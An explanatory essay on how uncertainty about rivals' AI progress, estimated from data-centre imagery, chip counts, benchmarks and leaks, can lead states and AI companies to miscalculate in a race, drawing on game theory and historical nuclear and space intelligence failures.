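# Secrecy about rivals' AI capabilities and the risk of miscalculation in races

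## How not knowing a rival's progress can do harm

States and companies that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) know their own progress much better than they know their rivals'. Suppose that two governments each back a leading AI project, and neither knows whether the other's project is two months behind its own or a year ahead. Each government's best choice depends on which is true. If the rival is two months behind, a government that stops for three months of safety tests will lose its lead. If the rival is a year ahead, skipping the tests will not close the gap, and it may make more sense to negotiate while the government still has something to offer. A frightened government might consider sabotage instead.

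Private information is something one party knows about itself that its rival can only estimate. The idea is central to the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement could spare both sides the losses of war. Part of his answer was that leaders know things about their own strength and willingness to fight that other states do not, and often gain by misrepresenting them. In an AI competition, the private information that matters most is capability, meaning what a project's systems can do.

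A government overestimates its rival when it believes the rival is further ahead than it really is, and underestimates it when it believes the rival is further behind. A miscalculation is a harmful choice that a party would not have made had it known its rival's true position. Luck and the quality of its evidence also affect whether a government miscalculates, however careful it is.

### Who the rivals are and what they are building

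A race is a competition in which each party expects to gain by reaching some level of capability before the others, and so has a reason to hurry. In most discussions, that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable person, or superintelligence, which would do them far better than any person. The term "race" is used loosely, however. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), each contributor was free to decide what it meant.

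The states in question are mainly the United States and China, and it is disputed whether they are racing at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They worry that American talk of a race could push China into one. If they are right, some of the hurry already comes from misreading the rival.

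Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also rivals, both of one another and of Chinese developers. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, points out that commercial developers now lead much of the most advanced work, on timelines that can differ from those of their governments. A state that wants to know how far a rival country has progressed therefore has to estimate the progress of several firms and how far the rival government could direct them. Karl Mueller, another contributor, suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that the US government could control an AGI that an American company had built.

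The AI models these rivals build are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called model weights. A training run is the long computation that finds good values for the weights by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting them little by little. Language models first learn from text, much of it from the internet, and then practise by trial and error on harder and harder problems.

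Compute is the amount of calculation available for, or used in, training and running models. It comes from specialised chips, which large developers house by the thousand in data centres. Rendall and colleagues note that more data and computing power have steadily improved performance for at least a decade. Outsiders therefore have good reason to watch compute, although it is only one ingredient of performance.

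The weights also matter, because whoever copies them has the model without paying for the training run or working out how to do it. A thief would still need compute to run the model. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in Kreps and colleagues, expects other states to be close behind the United States by default, because American companies cannot yet stop skilled state hackers. He expects a shortage of computing power to be the main limit on those states.

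### What a project can keep secret

"Secrecy" about an AI project can refer to four different things, and they do not always go together.

- **Existence:** whether there is a project at all. The largest efforts need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide, but a government could run a secret programme inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and believe in a programme that does not exist.
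- **Achievement:** what the project's systems can do, and how far they are from the next important step. This is the position in the race that the two governments in the opening example are trying to guess.
- **Method:** how the developers got there, including their algorithms, their data and the many small discoveries that make a training run succeed.
- **Intent:** what the owner means to do with the result. It might sell the system, build weapons with it, hold it back, or use it against a rival at the first opportunity.

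The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* shows that some parts of a country's AI programme are easier for rivals to observe than others. Satellite images and public records allow a fair estimate of a country's data centre capacity. It is much harder to tell from a distance which algorithms are running there or what the resulting models can do. A rival may therefore be confident that a project exists and still be badly wrong about what it has achieved.

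Owners also have different reasons for guarding each of the four. A company can show customers what a model does but keep its method secret, because rivals could copy the method once they saw it. Intent is hard to verify, since an inspector cannot observe it directly and the owner can change it later. An offer to "be more transparent" means little unless the owner says which of the four it would reveal.

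### What a probability means in a game model

Much of the theory about hidden capabilities uses game models, which are mathematical descriptions of a conflict that list the players, their choices, and each player's payoff from every outcome. These models represent a player's ignorance as a probability. One of the governments above might put 50 per cent on the rival being two months behind and 50 per cent on its being a year ahead. The rival's position is already fixed, so the probability measures only how strongly the government believes each possibility, given its evidence.

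The government then uses the probability to weigh its choices. Suppose that skipping the safety tests gains 30 points if the rival is two months behind, because preserving the lead outweighs the added risk of an accident. If the rival is a year ahead, skipping them loses 20 points, because it adds the same risk with no lead to preserve. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected gain is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5, so the government skips the tests. It would do so whenever it thought the chance that the rival was two months behind was above 40 per cent. If the rival turns out to have been a year ahead, the government has miscalculated, even though it worked out the expected gain correctly.

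Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that two fully rational players with the same information should reach the same estimate of how likely something is. On this view, if two rational governments disagree about the odds, one must know something the other does not. Fearon accepts that real analysts may read identical evidence differently because the subject is so complex, but he counts that as a limit on their rationality, not as private information.

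This second source of disagreement may be large for AI. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count aircraft or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of it as imprecise and frequently wrong. Two governments could therefore share all their information and still disagree about who was ahead.

### Three kinds of harm

The first kind of harm is a bargaining failure, a conflict that a bargain could have avoided. Because fighting harms both sides, there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to it. Suppose the two governments are negotiating limits on AI development and each privately believes it is ahead. Each holds out for the terms a leader could expect, but no treaty can give those terms to both. Formal bargaining models specify when such conflicting beliefs lead to war. The conflict could also be a trade embargo or a sabotage campaign.

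A mistaken estimate can also lead a government to attack a threat that does not exist. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, considers an attack meant to halt or slow a rival's "real or imagined progress toward more advanced AI" the most relevant route to conflict in the AGI race. He argues that, for deterrence, the actual speed of progress matters less than what leaders believe about it. A government that fears missing a dangerous project will tend to tolerate more false alarms, in which it mistakes a harmless project for a dangerous one.

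The remaining harm can occur without a hostile act. A developer that believes a rival is close behind may cut safety work to stay ahead, and if the rival was never close, it has taken the risk for nothing. Brundage reports in the same volume that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 allowing them to relax their safeguards if others did so. Such policies make a company's precautions depend on what it believes about its competitors. He also notes that outside testers were getting between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to more practised safety teams and partly to tighter competition. Researchers use race models to examine whether knowing more about a rival's position would make developers more careful.

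The contributors to Kreps and colleagues disagree about how much of the danger comes from ignorance, as opposed to the competition itself. Kreps holds that uncertainty drives miscalculation more than capability does, and that the murky period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous one. She would accept faster development if rivals could see enough of it to form steady expectations. Brundage thinks the pace itself is the problem, because developers competing fiercely to be first will cut corners on safety and security. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* raises the further possibility that learning more about an adversary's progress could make a country more frightened, and so more inclined to attack.

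### Preemptive and preventive attack

Preemptive and preventive attacks have different motives and depend on different estimates, though people often use the two words interchangeably. *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, gives the standard distinction. A state attacks preemptively when it believes its enemy is about to attack and it wants to strike first. It attacks preventively when it expects the enemy to become more dangerous later and it would rather fight sooner.

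The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. RAND calls it arguably the only unambiguous preemptive war of the preceding hundred years. Preventive attacks are more common and include Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The US government called the 2003 war preemptive, which has blurred the distinction ever since. Writers on AI sometimes also call a strike to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence "pre-emptive", but it is preventive unless the rival is about to attack.

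A government considering a preemptive attack is responding to forces that already exist, so the harder question is whether the rival is preparing to attack or taking precautions. A government considering a preventive attack has to forecast what the rival will be able to do in several years, which leaves a lot of room for error. German leaders in 1914 believed that Russia's industrial growth would soon make it too strong to defeat. According to RAND, they overestimated how fast Russia was developing, but their belief still helped push Europe into war.

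The distinction between a long-term threat and an urgent one is not always clear. Osirak was a long-term threat, but Israel believed it would soon lose its chance to deal with the reactor. An AI project could seem both long-term and urgent in the same way if a government thought its rival was a few weeks from a system that would put the rival beyond reach. Mueller's list of possible means of attack includes cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers.

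### When both sides know everything and still fight

States can go to war over a rising rival even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is and will be. This can happen because of a commitment problem, in which one state cannot bind itself to keep a promise.

In a simple example, two states dispute revenue of 100 a year for two years. War in the first year would give the winner both years' revenue, and any war costs each side 10. Both states know that the declining state would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war in the first year, and that the rising state's AI programme will reduce that chance to 10 per cent in the second.

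War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the declining state and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the rising state. Both would do better with a peaceful division of 140 and 60. But the rising state can hand over at most 100 this year, so it would have to pay the other 40 next year. By then the declining state could expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting for the money, so the rising state would have no reason to pay. The declining state foresees this and attacks, because it expects 130 from war and at most 100 from peace.

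The figures are invented, but the reasoning is Fearon's. He stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. Powell (2006) traces this and related commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power. Perfect intelligence would not have prevented the war in the example, because neither side had anything left to find out. The war was therefore not a miscalculation, which by definition involves a choice that someone would have changed had they known the truth.

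Real cases can combine uncertainty with a commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that uncertainty makes preventive war possible even when the supposedly rising state is not trying to gain power. Their main case is Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration feared the shift in power that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would bring, as in a typical commitment problem, but the nuclear programme it believed in did not exist.

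## What outsiders can and cannot see of an AI project

A government has to estimate its rival's progress from outward signs to avoid fearing a programme that does not exist or missing a real one. Data centres are easier to observe than algorithms. Chips, which leave sales records, and released models, which anyone can test, fall between the two.

### Buildings and electricity

The largest AI data centres are hard to miss. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate that Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. Colossus belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and contained 200,000 AI chips.

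Satellite images cannot show chips under a roof, so analysts look at the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Analysts count and measure the cooling units to estimate how much heat they can remove. From that, they infer how much power the equipment inside can draw and how many chips that power could run.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this method to a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They did the work for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. The site has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings, but one zone had far fewer cooling towers, so they judged it unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.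 Three of these seemed to be running, based on clues such as coloured smears in the images where fans were turning and apparent water vapour above a cooling tower.

Cottier and Bye still had to guess which chips were inside Horinger. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and assuming that four months pass between sale and use, they estimated that it held about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. To compare these with American chips, they converted them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. The total was 81,000, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central figure is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The range corresponds to between 3 and 12 per cent, so the uncertainty in the chip count doesn't change the finding that Horinger is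 far smaller.

Such estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which tracks construction at the site over time, puts its capacity at 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, 41,000 in May and 81,000 in August. By August, an estimate based on the March images would have been too low by a factor of four.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI's cooling calculations gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's Colossus site, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts. Aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there, though xAI had permits for only 15, so outside observers can sometimes detect an expansion that the owner has not announced.

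The Federation's other case shows the opposite error, an announcement that overstated construction progress. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, reported that the "steel structures" of its Ajman site were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. But it had also first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. A rival that believed the first date would have expected the computing power more than a year too early.

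Satellite images work best on large sites whose location the analyst already knows. Smaller data centres can sit inside ordinary commercial buildings, and even a very large one may look like any other industrial hall. Pilz and colleagues' catalogue of 500 AI supercomputers grew into a public database, which Epoch AI estimated to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity in March 2025. A state could also hide a data centre. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that China might place one at an aluminium smelter, where its power use would blend in. It warns that the United States might discover major Chinese advances one to two years late.

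### Chips bought, made, smuggled and rented

Another approach is to count chips instead of buildings. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the AI chips that Chinese companies can get from every source.

| Source of China's compute | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
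| Made by Chinese companies | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Rented in foreign data centres | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Total (H100-equivalents) | 1.8 million | 2.8 million | 4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Rented computing power is the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. The American government may therefore be unsure how much computing power its rival is using inside the United States.

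The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low estimates to the sum of the four high ones. The true total would be at either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the range may be wider than necessary. A colleague who started instead from the computing power needed to train and run China's models also arrived at about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within a factor of ten.

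Such estimates depend heavily on guesses about undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer many times draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. For the export-side estimate, it started with indictments and press investigations, which pointed to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the figure up for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of cases come to light, with a middle value of 25 per cent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate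 depends heavily on the detection rate. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, a 10 per cent rate implies a million in all, while an 80 per cent rate implies 125,000.

On the Chinese side, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the dealer side. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled in.

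The uncertainty is probably even larger. Averaging the two sides narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and some of the same chips may appear in the evidence for both. Earlier estimates gave similar answers, but they share much of their method. Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on one by the Center for a New American Security, and ChinaTalk based its smuggling estimate on the same work. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single news story about employees of the server maker Supermicro who allegedly diverted some $2.5 billion of equipment.

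An H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit. Nvidia's H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, has low arithmetic speed but a lot of fast memory. It counts for little in H100-equivalents, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. Any count also goes out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year, so a count that was accurate a year ago would now cover less than a third of the world's capacity.

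### China's official total

China publishes a national figure of its own. A vice-minister of industry announced on 21 April 2026 that the country's intelligent computing capacity had reached 1,882 EFLOPS by the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One exaflop (EFLOPS) is a billion billion calculations a second.

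The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared this total with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Most of the difference comes from how computing power is measured rather than concealment. The Top500 measures calculations on long, precise numbers, while AI chips use shorter numbers and do far more calculations per second. The Star reports that the Chinese total would fall to between 120 and 230 exaflops on the Top500's standard. That is still several hundred times the ranking's figure for China, but Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their most advanced machines.

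By the end of June the official total had risen to 2,185 exaflops. Xinhua (2026) specifies that this counts calculations on 16-bit numbers, so it can be roughly converted into a number of chips. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply that one H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, and AI chips typically perform half as many on 16-bit numbers. At 10¹⁵ calculations a second per chip, 2,185 exaflops is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s.

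The same conversion can be used to check the independent estimates against official figures. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, reports an official total of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's count, excluding chips rented abroad, is 1.8 million. The two are surprisingly close, but this would be partly luck if the official total leaves out smuggled chips.

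Analysts who don't convert computing figures to the same units can badly misjudge the gap between rivals. CSIS compared a Chinese target of 300 exaflops for 2025 with the 8,840 exaflops it attributed to the major American AI companies at the end of 2024, and found a thirtyfold gap. But it assumed each H100 could do 4 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, four times its speed on 16-bit numbers. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, gives the Chinese target in 32-bit calculations, which are slower still. Much of the gap therefore came from the difference in units.

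Even a correct total of computing equipment doesn't show how heavily the equipment is used. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives an average rack utilisation of 71.4 per cent for China's computing facilities, but a full rack may still hold idle chips. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from a Chinese state research institute, reports that use varies widely among AI data centres, especially those built by local governments. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* (2026) calls the country's AI computing power overbuilt and underused.

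Outsiders also can't tell from a national total how much of the capacity one developer could use for a single training run. CCTV News counts 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each. CSIS argues that the important question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one company to match the American leaders.

The Chinese government may soon know the country's total computing power much better than outsiders do. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry now monitors computing power nationwide. The United States publishes no comparable figure, because private companies own most of its data centres and measure them in different ways.

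### Released models

A released model is the best direct evidence of capability that outsiders can get without the developer's help. They can run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare its score with other models' scores.

Small differences in benchmark scores may be due to chance. On a benchmark of 100 independent questions, a model that gets 80 per cent right in the long run will usually score between 72 and 88, so a three-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. A longer test reduces this error, but the score will still be too high if the developer trained the model on the test questions or close copies of them, and too low if the testers give the model too little time or poor tools.

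A model's rank can also change while the model stays the same. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the testing platform Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September the model had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer ones.

### Papers, leaks and hiring

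Developers often publish a technical report with a model. If the report gives the number of weights and the amount of training text, outsiders can estimate the compute used in the main training run, which takes roughly six calculations per weight in use for each word or word fragment of text. The estimate leaves out failed experiments and much of the later training by trial and error, so it is a poor guide to how much compute the whole project used.

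Many technical reports on AI models omit the hardware used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no information on the chips used for at least 40 per cent of top models. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. News reports have linked the Chinese company DeepSeek to Ascend, but its technical reports do not confirm this. An analyst who counted only disclosed cases could easily underestimate how far Chinese developers can do without Nvidia's chips.

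Leaks sometimes reveal what outsiders otherwise can't see, though they need checking too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discussed the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems in detail. It also examines whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as Meituan claims.

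Job advertisements and the movements of well-known researchers can show what a company wants to work on. They are weaker evidence of what it has achieved, since a company may hire specialists because a project is going well or because it is stuck. If researchers stop publishing, they may have joined a secret project, or their employer may have become more protective of its methods.

### What stays inside the laboratory

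Suppose a government knows a rival has just finished a large training run and wants to estimate its size. It believes the rival used between 20,000 and 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so they might have achieved 30 to 50 per cent of that speed. The run lasted between 60 and 120 days, and a day has 86,400 seconds.

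- Low estimate: 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations
- High estimate: 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ calculations

The high estimate is about eight times the low one. The government also does not know how good the rival's algorithms are. If they could be anywhere from a third as efficient as its own to three times as efficient, the same run could be equivalent to anything from 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 7.8 × 10²⁶ calculations with the government's own methods, a range of about 75-fold.

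The quantities are unlikely to all lie at their extremes at once. If each range covers 90 per cent of the possibilities and the errors are independent, the combined range is about 3.5-fold for compute alone and 13-fold with algorithms included. On either calculation, uncertainty about the algorithms widens the range more than uncertainty about chips, speed and time combined. This is one reason a capable model from a company with modest hardware, such as DeepSeek's in January 2025, can surprise outsiders.

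Data are just as hard to observe. Two developers could use the same number of chips for the same number of days and end up with very different models because one trained its model on better problems.

Outsiders also struggle to tell how much of a project's research its AI systems already do. This affects forecasts more than estimates of current capabilities. A rival that is six months behind will stay six months behind if both sides advance at the same speed, but it will catch up in six months if its AI systems have doubled the pace of its research. Its released models might look the same in both cases when the government makes its estimate.

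### Models held back from release

The public often cannot use a laboratory's best model. Developers need time to test a new model and make it cheap enough to run, and they may want to use it themselves before competitors can study it.

Several companies showed in 2026 that they had unreleased models. On 6 October, OpenAI posted mathematical papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers with results in cryptography from an internal version of its model Claude (The Record, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new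 frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. While the pause lasts, Anthropic's public models will be a poor guide to what its internal models can do.

A laboratory's published results set a minimum for what it can do. They do not show when it finished the model, or how good the model is at tasks for which the laboratory chose not to publish results.

Delays before release can distort a comparison of countries' AI capabilities. The true American lead is the lead among released models, plus the time American companies hold their best models back, minus the time Chinese companies do. Suppose released Chinese models are three months behind American ones. If American companies wait five months before release and Chinese companies wait one, the true lead is 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 months. If an outsider knows only that each side waits between zero and six months, the United States could be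 anywhere from nine months ahead to three months behind.

### Why measures of the US–China gap disagree

Estimates from the autumn of 2026 of how far China trails the United States in AI differ widely. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at about 3 per cent in October, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts China two to three months behind. A month later, the technology analyst Dan Wang put the American laboratories six to nine months ahead in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

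A percentage and a number of months can both correctly describe the same gap in scores, and the conversion between them depends on how fast scores are rising. A 3 per cent gap is three months if the best score rises by 1 per cent a month, but six months if it rises by half a per cent a month.

The percentage gap between two models also shrinks as their scores approach the top of a test. If one model scores 60 out of 100 and another scores 50, the second is 17 per cent behind. If they score 97 and 94, the second is only 3 per cent behind but makes twice as many mistakes. A shrinking gap may therefore mean that the trailing country is catching up or that the test has become too easy to separate the best models.

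The apparent gap between Chinese and American models also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest just after a strong Chinese release and grows again with each American one. A measurement based on Kimi K3 would have made China look closer to the United States in July than in September.

Outside estimates of the American lead over China in AI computing power vary widely. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one, but did not adjust for the greater speed of the American chips. Wang puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine to one.

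Counting rented chips differently can by itself produce differences of this size. ChinaTalk puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of 20 million worldwide. If the American side has all the rest, its advantage is about six to one. If the roughly one million that Chinese companies rent abroad are counted as American, because the United States could cut off access to them, the advantage rises to about ten to one. The gap in chip production is wider still. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei.

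Parrack considers the gap in computing power more important than a lead of a few months in research. As AI systems take over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If Parrack is right, the American lead could grow even while tests of released models show the two countries almost level.

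## How rivals have been overestimated and underestimated

It may be years before anyone can say which estimate of the AI gap between China and the United States was right. Older technological races are easier to judge, because archives, captured documents and later events have shown where the rivals stood. American officials overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb during the Second World War and underestimated the Soviet Union's after it, although many of the same people worked on both estimates.

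### The German atomic bomb

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Germany in the winter of 1938–39 that uranium atoms can split, and a secret German uranium programme began in April 1939. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, reports that in 1942 American scientists thought Germany was six months to two years ahead of them. Germany had led the world in physics for decades and had the industry needed to build an atomic bomb, and nobody in Washington doubted that Hitler would pay for one.

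The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the US government spending so much on a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project. The fear of a German bomb had some basis. Walker judges that the two countries' projects were comparable until the summer of 1942 and had achieved similar results.

The German and American nuclear projects then diverged. The German army had already concluded that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war, and had handed it to a civilian agency. In February 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg, in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, told senior officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive "of unimaginable force", but very hard to obtain. On 4 June he spoke to the armaments minister, Albert Speer. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Speer understood that the technical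 groundwork alone would take at least two years, even with the strongest possible support. The government kept a modest reactor project going but did not order a bomb. The United States made its largest investments, in factories and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, after that decision.

British intelligence noticed the change first. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) describes how R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, studied German journals that reached London through Sweden and Switzerland. They contained papers on nuclear fission research that was done in 1940 or 1941 but not submitted until between February and April 1942. Jones concluded that Germany had been pursuing a bomb early in the war, but that the research had presumably lost its military importance, since the censors were now releasing it.

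The British were sure by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German atomic bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994). They seem to have made little effort to tell the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and those scientists did not accept what they did hear. The Americans took another year to reach the same conclusion. Papers that an American intelligence mission captured in Strasbourg late in 1944 convinced the remaining doubters in Washington.

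German physicists, meanwhile, underestimated the Allies. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) reports that the physicists believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg, by then a prisoner in England, at first attributed the news to "some dilettante in America".

Some scientists who had supported an American bomb later said that a correct estimate of Germany's progress would have changed what they did. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, recalls asking to leave Los Alamos when it became evident, in late 1944, that Germany had abandoned its bomb. Albert Einstein never worked on the project, but he had warned President Roosevelt of the danger in a 1939 letter. He told Newsweek that he "would have done nothing" had he known that Germany would fail, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*.

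It is less clear that the US government would have stopped. Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed after the German threat had gone. Some wanted to see whether their calculations were right, some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The overestimate of the German threat is a much better explanation for the project's start than for its continuation.

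### The Soviet bomb and Sputnik

American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Soviet spies had helped by stealing American designs, but Houghton attributes the failed forecast mainly to a low opinion of the Soviet Union. Many American scientists and officials considered Soviet science backward. Groves thought Soviet industry would need 20 years. Others argued that a dictatorship was too rigid for this kind of research, and cited Germany's failure to build a bomb as proof.

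American leaders thought they had plenty of time before the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb, so they broke up the intelligence organisation that had investigated the German bomb and spread its staff across several agencies. Analysts received little information, so they guessed the Soviet timeline from how long the work had taken in the United States and Germany. Their reassuring guesses removed any urgency about collecting better information.

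Even the Soviet test did not change many minds. Houghton describes American commentators who attributed it to forced labour, skimping on safety or captured German scientists. The last explanation was especially weak, since the Germans had never come close to building a bomb and the Western Allies had captured their best scientists.

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 therefore came as another shock. The Soviet government had announced in 1955 that it planned to launch a satellite, so secrecy alone does not explain the surprise. In August 1957 it had also successfully tested an intercontinental missile, which the United States did not do until November 1958. In Houghton's account, American officials accepted only after Sputnik that Soviet science had equalled theirs and in some fields surpassed it. They then began to rebuild their scientific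 intelligence.

After Sputnik showed that the United States had underestimated Soviet rocketry, some American estimates erred in the other direction. Within five weeks of the launch, a panel of government advisers warned of a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist. People who have just been embarrassed by an underestimate may struggle to trust the next reassuring report, even when it is right.

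### DeepSeek-R1 and the shrinking American lead

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts put American AI three years or more ahead of China's, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On many tests it performed about as well as o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released only months before.

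AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 as a possible intelligence failure. It quotes The Cipher Brief, a security news site, which reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The Cipher Brief inferred that American intelligence agencies had not warned them of what DeepSeek had achieved. That is plausible, but it relies on what officials said afterwards, and they may have ignored or forgotten a warning.

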